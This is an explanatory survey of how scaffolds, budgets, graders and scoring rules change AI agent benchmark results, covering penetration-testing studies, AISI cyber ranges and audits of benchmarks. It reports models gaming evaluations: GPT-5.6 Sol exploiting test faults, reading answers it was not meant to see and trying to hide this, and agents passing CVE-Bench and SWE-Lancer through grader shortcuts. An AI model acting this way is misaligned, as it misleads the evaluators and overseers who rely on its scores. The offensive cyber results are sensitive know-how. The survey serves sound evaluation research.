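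An agent can also end its runs normally and still score poorly. On ClawMark, a test of office-style work spread over several days, Kimi K2.7 ended every run normally in Codex but scored 12 out of 100, while in OpenCode it ended only 88% of its runs normally but scored 70. An evaluator who looked only for crashes and time-outs would have missed the problem in Codex. Zhang and colleagues found that Kimi sometimes planned an action in Codex and then never took it, but this doesn't explain the low score, because it affected only 7% of the runs and those scored almost as well as the rest.

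Changing the scaffold doesn't always change how models rank. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on long AI research tasks in Claude Code, OpenCode and each model's own scaffold, and the order of the three models stayed the same. The best of three attempts hardly depended on the scaffold, while the average of three varied a little more, which suggests that the scaffold mainly affected how reliably the models performed. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks, in which scores shifted but the order of agents stayed fairly stable. Reversals seem most likely when two models are close in ability or when one of them works badly with a particular scaffold. The first condition is common among leading models, and an evaluator can't rule out the second without trying another scaffold.

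Comparing models can also mislead readers when the scores come from different scaffolds. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, many people, including TNW, compared its 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard scaffold. With both models in the Standard scaffold, Astra scores 62.7%, which reduces its lead from 92 points to 55.

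In ARC Prize's full results, Astra with reasoning switched off scored 35.2% in the Standard scaffold and 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. The second score is 34 points higher than Astra's best result in the Standard scaffold, which came at maximum reasoning effort. If the model produced no hidden reasoning with reasoning switched off, the Provider Adapter had none to preserve, so the gain must have come from keeping or condensing the rest of the conversation. On the games it solved in both scaffolds, Astra used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter.

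### Why the studies disagree

Chance explains some of the disagreement. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of the same agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to six points. They calculate that a test with 45 tasks will detect a true difference of 12 points only about half the time, while a test with 445 tasks will detect a five-point difference 80% of the time. Many published comparisons use a single run of a few dozen tasks. But gaps of 30 points or more, such as those on CORE-Bench and ARC-AGI-3, need another explanation.

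The number of points a scaffold adds also depends on the model's starting score. If a better scaffold prevents half of all failures, a model that scored 40% gains 30 points, while one that scored 90% gains only five. Measured by the share of failures prevented, the change on SWE-bench Verified is much smaller. The better set-up prevented 44% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures and 29% of Opus 5.5's, although the second figure is based on about eight tasks.

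On ARC-AGI-3, the effect even seems to have grown. OpenAI's changes to the scaffold closed 29% of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's score and a perfect score, while the Provider Adapter closed 96% of the gap for Astra at maximum effort. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of games and the score measures efficiency as well as success. But it shows that a strong model can score much lower in a scaffold that doesn't suit it.

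Shortening an agent's history does less harm on tasks where the agent can reread its files. But the differences between scaffolds can be small outside programming too. Liu and Han also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on spreadsheet editing and data analysis, and the results varied no more between scaffolds than between repeated runs.

I think the quality of the weaker scaffold explains more. METR and the CORE-Bench team both compared Claude Code with a general scaffold, using Opus 4.5. METR found no difference, but the CORE-Bench team found a gap of 36 points. The tasks differed, but so did the general scaffolds. METR's ReAct loop let the model work in its own way, while CORE-Agent gave it detailed instructions that had helped weaker models. The CORE-Bench team suspects that these instructions hold back more capable models. Similarly, the Standard scaffold on ARC-AGI-3 discards material that Astra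 can use very well.

The connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can greatly change the score. Liu and Han cite a case in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and found that the deciding factor was often whether the scaffold reported a failure in a form the model could use. Models started nearly all repairs themselves, but they needed information about what had gone wrong.

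So the scaffold does seem to matter less for strong models when the comparison is between two scaffolds that both work well with the model, at least in programming. There is little sign that strong models are becoming less sensitive to a scaffold that withholds information or gives them bad instructions, and such a scaffold may even lower their scores more because they are capable of more without it. The GAIA results also fit this distinction, since Opus did equally well in the two scaffolds with the same tools and much worse in the third.

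Training with a particular scaffold is the hardest cause to assess. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on the records of one scaffold lost up to 29 points when run in another, while the same models without that training varied far less. The CORE-Bench team's other explanation for Opus 4.5's result was that Anthropic may have tuned the model for Claude Code. If that were the main reason, METR should have seen an advantage for Claude Code too.

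A company's own scaffold isn't reliably the best one for its model. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared five companies' scaffolds with the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect on 570 cases, with three attempts at each. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in its company's scaffold than in Inspect, and GLM scored 6.8 points lower in its own, while Claude, GPT and Qwen showed no clear difference. A model with similar totals in both scaffolds can still solve different cases in each. If a case counts as solved when at least two of the three attempts succeed, Qwen solved 75 cases only in its own scaffold and 59 only in Inspect.

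Developers can also train a model to work in many scaffolds. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, says that varied tools and formats in the training data kept the model's performance stable across six scaffolds. Liu and Han's results partly agree. For this model, they ruled out a difference of more than about three points between any two scaffolds on the 445 easier tasks, but on the 45 hardest tasks it had the largest gap between scaffolds of any model they tested.

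## Tests on networks and against human professionals

An attack on an organisation rarely depends on a single flaw. The attacker has to search many machines, choose where to spend time, and use access to one machine to reach the next. Researchers have tested agents on this kind of work, with permission, on a real university network, emulated company networks, and ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. Runs can last for hours and fill the context window many times, so performance depends more on the scaffold's memory and planning than it does in tests on single flaws.

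### Ten professionals and eight agents

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten security professionals each spent about ten hours testing a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Eight agents tested the same networks from the same kind of starting computer. Two used ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers built, and the other six used existing scaffolds.

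ARTEMIS has a supervisor that keeps a to-do list and assigns tasks to subagents, each with a prompt written for its task. A separate module tries to reproduce each reported flaw before submitting it. When the supervisor decides it has finished, the scaffold summarises the work, clears the history and starts another session.

Lin and colleagues scored each valid finding by adding a severity weight, from 1 to 8, to a measure of technical complexity. If D is the difficulty of detecting the flaw and E the difficulty of exploiting it, then:

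complexity = D + E if the participant exploited the flaw
complexity = D − 0.2 × E if the participant only confirmed it

The best professional scored 111.4 and the weakest 25.4. The agents did as follows:

| Scaffold | Model | Place out of 15 | Score | Valid submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Five models in turn as supervisor, Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents | 2nd | 95.2 | 9 of 11 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 7th | 53.2 | 6 of 11 |
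| Codex | GPT-5 | 11th | 38.6 | 4 of 7 |
| Cy-Agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 14th | 23.6 | 4 of 7 |
| Cy-Agent | GPT-5 | 15th | 19.4 | 4 of 5 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | – | No findings | – |
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | – | No findings | – |
| Incalmo | GPT-5 | – | No findings | – |

GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals when run in ARTEMIS, two when run in Codex and none when run in Cy-Agent, the simple loop from Cybench. Someone who tested it only in Cy-Agent would have concluded that it was worse than every professional in the study.

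The scoring formula affects some places in the ranking. The professional whose findings had the highest total severity came fourth, apparently because they exploited only three of 13 flaws and confirmed the rest. But GPT-5's three scores would be in the same order if Lin and colleagues had counted only severity or only complexity.

Two of the three agents that found nothing did so because their models refused the task. Lin and colleagues saw no refusals in ARTEMIS, which used the same models, and conclude that the scaffold and prompts explain the difference. A zero caused by a refusal is evidence about the model's safeguards in that set-up but not about its ability, so evaluators should report refusals separately from failed attempts.

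### Persistence, structure and cost

ARTEMIS's subagents run on a modified version of Codex, so comparing GPT-5 in ARTEMIS with GPT-5 in Codex roughly shows what the supervisor, the custom prompts and the checking of results add to an ordinary agent loop.

The agents also ran for very different lengths of time. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes and Cy-Agent in just under two hours, while Lin and colleagues counted the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's 16-hour runs. They treat the ability to keep working as part of the scaffold, which is reasonable, since a user of Codex would have got the same short run. However, a few lines of code to restart Codex whenever it stopped might have narrowed the gap in results, and the study had no such baseline.

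ARTEMIS's advantage disappeared on short tasks. With GPT-5, it solved 48.6% of the Cybench puzzles and Cy-Agent solved 45.9%, a difference of one task out of 37. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. They had not expected much improvement on these puzzles, because ARTEMIS adds planning and organisation, not security knowledge. The two scaffolds finished eight places apart on the network, so comparing scaffolds on short tasks can be a poor guide to how they compare on long ones.

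Lin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two versions of ARTEMIS to the models, but this is uncertain because the better version also switched its supervisor between sessions among five models from three companies. They ran each version only once and acknowledge that their samples were too small for statistical tests.

The agents made many more invalid reports than the professionals did. Of the professionals' 71 submissions, 69 were valid, compared with 27 of 41 from the five agents that submitted anything. Even ARTEMIS, with its checking module, had error rates of 18% and 45%, though one of the five rejected reports behind the 45% was a duplicate. ARTEMIS once reported a successful login because the server had replied "OK", when the server had sent it back to the login page.

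A person looking at the screen can easily avoid that mistake. Other results also depended on the tools. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw through a graphical interface, while ARTEMIS struggled with such interfaces and missed it. But both versions of ARTEMIS found a flaw on an old server that all ten professionals missed because their browsers would not load the server's page.

The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four flaws it had missed, allowing up to two hours at each level of detail. It found every flaw at least once. They conclude that its main difficulty was recognising where to look, not carrying out the attack. The original score therefore understated what GPT-5 could exploit, though an agent that needs hints from someone who already knows about the flaw is much less useful to an attacker.

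ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour with GPT-5 and $59 with the mixture of models, while the researchers put the cost of a professional at $60. The GPT-5 version came seventh, and the mixture beat nine of the ten professionals. Over ten hours, the hourly costs come to roughly $30 per valid finding with GPT-5 and $66 with the mixture. These figures cover only the charges for using the models, and leave out the researcher who watched every session and the people who had to check the invalid reports.

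### From intentions to commands

Incalmo found nothing on the university network, but it had done extremely well on the networks its own designers built. In *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic created 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, some modelled on real breaches. The agent had to obtain at least one critical asset, such as the contents of a protected database.

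Incalmo puts a layer between the model and the command line, which contains the expertise needed to carry out the model's plans. For example, to set the same time zone on 30 computers, a model in an ordinary loop has to write the commands for each computer, read the errors and keep track of which computers it has done. With a layer like Incalmo's, the model would give one instruction, and a specialised program would carry it out and record the result.

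With Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks. The next best system, a plain command line with a prompt that a security expert helped write, succeeded on three with the same model. Incalmo's successful runs took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 each.

Singer and colleagues examined the weaker system on ten of the networks and found that it completed only 1–30% of the necessary tasks, depending on the model. It spent effort on irrelevant tasks, made mistakes in its commands and filled its history with output. The new layer, Incalmo, addressed all three problems. With it, even Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller and older model, succeeded on most of the networks, so on this benchmark the layer mattered more than model size.

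Much of that success is due to the people who wrote the layer, who also built the benchmark. A model that gives an instruction and receives a finished result has shown that it can plan an attack, but not that it could have executed the attack itself. In its account of an earlier version, Anthropic said that some of the tools had been made with these scenarios in mind and that attacking real networks would require new ones.

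The university test supports this caution. According to Lin and colleagues, Incalmo stalled there at an early stage because its sequence of tasks was too rigid. This was a single run with GPT-5, which Singer and colleagues could not test because OpenAI's safeguards blocked it. Even so, the drop from 37 of 40 networks to no findings is large and suggests that a scaffold with a lot of built-in knowledge may work well only where that knowledge applies.

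### Newer models with standard tools

Anthropic's account of the earlier version describes tests of six models on ten networks. Models using Incalmo completed multistage attacks on nine of the ten. Without it, no model completed an attack on any network, and the best result was a single stolen file.

By January 2026 Anthropic had published a follow-up, *AI Models on Realistic Cyber Ranges*, which reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could now succeed on a minority of the networks with standard open-source tools and no custom layer. In a passage quoted in botwerks' *claude's getting better at evil* (2026), Anthropic says the model instantly recognised a publicly known vulnerability and wrote code to exploit it, without looking it up or needing to revise the code.

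The model evidently now had some of the ability that the layer had supplied. This fits the idea that stronger models need less help from a scaffold, but it doesn't show that they need none. Without the layer, the model succeeded on only a minority of networks, far fewer than the 37 out of 40 that an older model managed with Incalmo. Sonnet 4 had already obtained at least one asset on three networks from a plain command line, so success without the layer wasn't entirely new. Recalling a well-known vulnerability from training is also useful only against networks that still have it.

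### A 32-step attack

The UK's AI Security Institute uses one general scaffold and compares models in it. Its range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, starting after the attacker has gained initial access. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. It has since built harder ranges, and the main results so far are:

| Range and date of report | Model | Complete attacks |
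|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
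| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the limit of 100 million tokens per run but does not describe the scaffold. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a research paper from the institute, describes it as a standard ReAct-style loop with compaction, common security tools and some additional ones. If the average request contained 100,000 tokens, the limit would allow about 1,000 turns.

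On average, Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed 22. (A checkpoint is a saved version of a model that its developer may still be training.) Three of Mythos Preview's ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. It seems that a few steps in the middle stopped most runs, and that runs which got past them could usually finish.

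The budget was decisive. AISI reports that no model it tested could complete the range with less than 30 million tokens.

The first Mythos Preview checkpoint was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected more tokens to bring further gains. McFadyen and colleagues studied the newer checkpoint and four other models. They counted a model as having levelled off if, over the last doubling of the budget, from 50 to 100 million tokens, its score rose at a rate of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With 32 steps and five runs per model, one extra step in one run would exceed that rate, so a model could count as levelled off only if none of its runs got further during that doubling.

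Three of the five models were still improving by this measure. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had levelled off at a high one. More tokens would probably have made few of that checkpoint's failed runs succeed, but a different scaffold might have helped. McFadyen and colleagues list their use of a single simple scaffold as the first limitation of their work.

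AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports both the increase from three complete attacks to six and the change of checkpoint. Ten runs per checkpoint are too few to measure the improvement well. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, provides better evidence of progress. The first checkpoint never completed it, while the newer one completed it in three of ten attempts.

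Both checkpoints were called "Claude Mythos Preview", so a table that lists scores only by model name would show two different results under the same name. GPT-5.5's score also differs between reports. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives two complete attacks out of ten, while AISI's May report gives three.

### A range with defences

AISI's first two ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The university test was more realistic in most ways, but the IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked.

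ARTEMIS ran up to eight subagents at once, and working on several targets in parallel was one of its advantages over people. On a network whose staff were trying to stop it, that much activity might have been detected sooner than a slower agent's. These tests can't show whether the scaffold that finds the most flaws would also last longest against a security team.

According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built the Zero Energy cyber range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The range has automated protection on its computers and several other defences, and its builders did not plant an attack route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

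The five-hour figure in that headline came from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 per success. Under the university study's ten-hour limit, at least half of each model's successes would have counted as failures. A limit of 70 million tokens would have had the same effect for GPT-6.2 Astra.

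GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is much more informative than three successes in ten. The 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is about 76% to 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If AISI ran all three models in the same scaffold, as it did with the models on The Last Ones, the difference must come mainly from the models.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable, since AISI also noted that a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could raise the score. But real attackers may face harder conditions than the models did, because AISI tested the models without their usual safeguards, switched off a Windows security feature that didn't work properly in the simulation, and had no staff watching the network. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security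 Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh warns that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

A set-up error also helped the models. They began with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though without login details, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI plans to correct the error and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Comparing the two should show how much the 23 successes depended on the extra access.

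## Audits of benchmarks and published scores

The set-up error in AISI's Zero Energy range gave every model the same extra access, but other faults help some agents more than others. If a grader accepts a shortcut, an agent with more tools, steps or attempts is more likely to find it, and the extra points look like evidence that its scaffold is better.

### Faults in ten benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used tests of agents. They checked each test for task validity, meaning that an agent can solve each task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and for outcome validity, meaning that a pass from the grader shows that the agent solved the task. Seven of the ten had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten left out information that readers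 need to interpret the scores.

Some of the errors were large. In τ-bench, a test of customer service, some airline customers make impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the grader checks that nothing in the database has changed. An agent that returns only empty replies therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% that a GPT-4o agent solved. In SWE-Lancer, a programming test, agents could score 100% without solving any tasks by overwriting the files that checked their work.

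Benchmark faults can also make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer. Thirteen of its 46 web browser tasks relied on live websites that had since changed, which lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag puzzles, met all the auditors' criteria for tasks and grading. (Andy Zhang, who led its development, was one of the auditors.) It lost points only for reporting. For example, its developers gave no measure of statistical significance and no score for a trivial agent.

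### Two corrections to CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench, the set of 40 flaws in web applications, had both kinds of fault. One of its eight goals is to make the application send a request to a server it should not contact. The grader counted any request to that server as a success, but the agent was on the same internal network and could contact the server directly, without attacking the application.

According to *CVE-Bench v2.0*, the developers became suspicious when a GPT-4o agent kept passing one of the more complex tasks, and they found from the logs that it was using the shortcut. In version 2.0, the server accepts requests only from the web application. This change affects three tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%.

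The second fault concerned time-based SQL injection, in which an attacker works out what a database contains from how long the site takes to respond. The grader searched the database's log for a command that causes a delay. A logged command may not have run, so an agent could pass without a working attack. Zhu, Jin and colleagues put the resulting overestimate at 32.5 percentage points. Version 2.0 grades these attacks more strictly.

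Neither figure can be subtracted directly from the scores in the original paper. An overestimate of 32.5 points is 13 of the 40 tasks, but the best score Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues reported for any scaffold was 25%, so the larger figure must come from other runs. The 10% is also hard to interpret because it could be in percentage points or relative to the earlier score. Three tasks are only 7.5% of the benchmark, so a fall of ten points would mean that at least one other task changed by chance. A relative fall of 10% would be much smaller.

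The faults could have distorted the comparison of scaffolds as well as the scores. The team of agents had sqlmap, which routinely sends delay commands when testing for this kind of flaw, so loose grading might have favoured the team. However, Fan and colleagues used version 2.1, which came after the corrections, and the team still beat the simple loop with all four of their models. The team's lead probably does not depend on the faulty grading, although the size of that lead in the original results may.

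### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Correcting a grader helps only if evaluators also decide how to treat runs in which the agent broke the rules. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited faults in the test set-up, obtained answers it was not meant to see, and tried to hide what it had done.

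METR calculated the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, in three ways. R&D World gives the results:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. Its longest tasks take a skilled person about a day, and it regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable.

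The estimates differ so much because of how METR calculates a time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a human expert needs. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of that time, the chance of success on a task of length t is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of runs on two-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, out of 100 runs, it succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 30 and cheats in 30. Fitting the curve to these two points gives:

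| Treatment of the 30 cheating runs | Success on 16-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 40% | 10 hours |
| Dropped | 57% | 28 hours |
| Successes | 70% | 420 hours |

When the cheating runs count as successes, the curve is still well above 50% at the longest tasks in the test. Estimating the time horizon then requires extending a nearly flat curve far beyond the data, so a small change in its slope changes the result by hundreds of hours.

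For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of rule changed the estimate by a factor of at least 24, with the same scaffold and runs. METR's own comparisons of scaffolds on the same kind of tasks had found no significant difference in time horizon, although *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* reports a gap of 28 percentage points between scaffolds. Few scaffold changes alter enough results on the longest tasks to have as large an effect as the choice of rule, but one could in principle. In the example above, a scaffold that turned the 30 cheating runs into honest successes would also raise the horizon from 10 to 420 hours.

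The scoring rule for cheating also affects GPT-5.6 Sol's rank. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos if cheating counts as failure, but far ahead of both if it counts as success.

None of the three rules is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure suits someone who wants to know how often the model will do the work as instructed, but a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success treats finding the answer file as the same as doing the work. Dropping the runs assumes that the model would otherwise have succeeded as often as in its honest runs, which is probably too generous if models tend to cheat when they are stuck. It also removes data from some of the most informative tasks.

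The number of cheating runs is uncertain too. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review them. Any cheating they miss counts as success. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, which presumably made cheating easier for METR to spot than for most outside evaluators. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post before publication.

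Cheating can be harder to define in exploitation tests, because the agent's job is to get around restrictions. An agent that enters through an easier flaw than the intended one has still broken into the application, while an agent that contacts CVE-Bench's server directly has not. Evaluators need to decide what counts as cheating before they see the results, since each choice will favour some agents.

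### How far published papers lag behind

Even a sound score can mislead readers who take it as a measure of what AI can currently do. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined papers that test language models in medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning. They use the term "publication elicitation gap" for the difference between what the best systems can do and what the literature reports. The gap arises because researchers often test older or cheaper models with little elicitation and describe the set-up incompletely.

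Their main figure measures only part of this. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper:

gap = ECI of the best model available on the test date − ECI of the best model the paper tested

The first version of the study gave a median gap of 10.85 points, and the revised version gives 10.45 points across 12,668 papers. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites the earlier median as coming from an audit of 4,766 papers, but 4,766 is only the number of papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could retrieve.

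The formula doesn't include the scaffold, the prompt or the budget, so a paper that tested the best available model with no tools would have a gap of zero. The median therefore shows how far the models researchers chose lag behind the best available ones, and can't be compared with the elicitation gaps that come from running one model in two scaffolds.

The size of the gap also depends on a guess about dates. Only 18.4% of the full texts say when the researchers ran their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assume that it was 180 days before publication, and they show what happens with other assumptions:

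| Assumed date, where the paper gives none | Papers | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Day of publication | 12,671 | 14.84 |
| 180 days earlier | 12,668 | 10.45 |
| 365 days earlier | 12,649 | 3.83 |
| None assumed; only papers that state a date | 746 | 3.52 |

The gap is positive in every row, so the typical paper tests a model behind the best one available, but how far behind is much less certain. The low figure for papers with stated dates could mean that 180 days is too short a delay, or that researchers who report dates tend to use newer models. Those papers also come disproportionately from medicine, where 28% state a date, compared with 5% in programming.

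The study has other limits. A single language model sorted the papers and extracted the data, although two people checked a sample. Many papers say only "ChatGPT", which the study treats as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Inferring the version from the paper's date instead lowers the median to 9.01. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they can't say how many conclusions a better model or set-up would have changed. They also left out cybersecurity, so their figures may not apply to exploitation tests.

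Their counts of what papers disclose are more useful for judging scaffolded scores. In the full texts, 71.9% of papers describe how they prompted the model. Of the papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% report whether it was on. Of those that tested a model able to use tools, 5.6% report whether it had access to any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) report every setting that applied to them.

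Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI. Its three core items are the exact model, the reasoning mode, and whether the paper makes a claim about the best available AI or something narrower. They estimate that reporting these would take about two sentences. That may be enough for a question-answering test, but an agent has many more settings that can change its score.

### What a report needs to state

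The faults in this section, and the differences between scaffolds in earlier studies, suggest a minimum list:

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, test date and reasoning setting | Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview got different results under one name |
| Scaffold version | Name, version, changes to defaults, and rule for shortening the history | Opus 4.5 scored 42% in one scaffold and 78% in another on CORE-Bench |
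| Tools | Every tool, and any limit on its output | Only one of CVE-Bench's three scaffolds had a specialist agent connected to sqlmap |
| Prompt | Full text, or a hash | Guidance raised the 2024 website agent from two flaws to 11 |
| Budget | Limits on steps, tokens, time and money, and how many runs reached them | Removing a $10 limit raised Opus 4.5 from 19% to 34% on CyberGym-E2E |
| Attempts | Number per task, and how they combine into a score | The same agent scored 40% per attempt and 87% within five |
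| Information given | Descriptions, source code, login details and web access | Without descriptions, that 87% fell to 7% |
| Grader | Version, excluded tasks and later corrections | CVE-Bench accepted attacks that had not worked |
| Cheating | Definition, method of detection, number of runs, and the score under other rules | GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours |

A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing one character of the text changes the code. Evaluators may have good reason to withhold an attack prompt, as the researchers did in 2024, and a hash lets them prove later that two runs used the same prompt. Readers can't judge the prompt's quality from its hash, so a trusted outside reviewer should still see the text.

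OpenAI reported some of the items on this list with its 90% score for GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench. The system card states what information the agent received, how many attempts it had, which version of the benchmark OpenAI used, and that OpenAI ran 34 of its 40 tasks. But it doesn't name the scaffold or give a step limit, so readers can't tell which tools the agent had, how the scaffold handled a long history, or whether the failed attempts ran out of steps.

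Another problem is that OpenAI used version 1.0, which came before the corrections. Unless OpenAI fixed the faults itself, some of the passes may be false. If the three tasks with the unprotected server were among the 34, they could account for up to nine of the 90 percentage points. If another 13 passes came from the loose grading of SQL injection, as many as in the audit's estimate, the true score would be about 43%. Even on that pessimistic assumption, the score would be more than three times GPT-4o's best in the same setting. The faults therefore don't undermine the conclusion that agents improved greatly, but they make the 90% figure hard to rely on. A count of the passes that used either shortcut would show how much the faults inflated it.

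*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* is a better model for reporting. Starace published his code and settings, listed each scaffold's tools and recorded where he departed from his plan, so readers can tell that the 28-point gap is not due to the loop alone. He also used dated model versions where the companies offered them. Google offered none for the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so someone who repeats that part of the study exactly may still be testing a different model.
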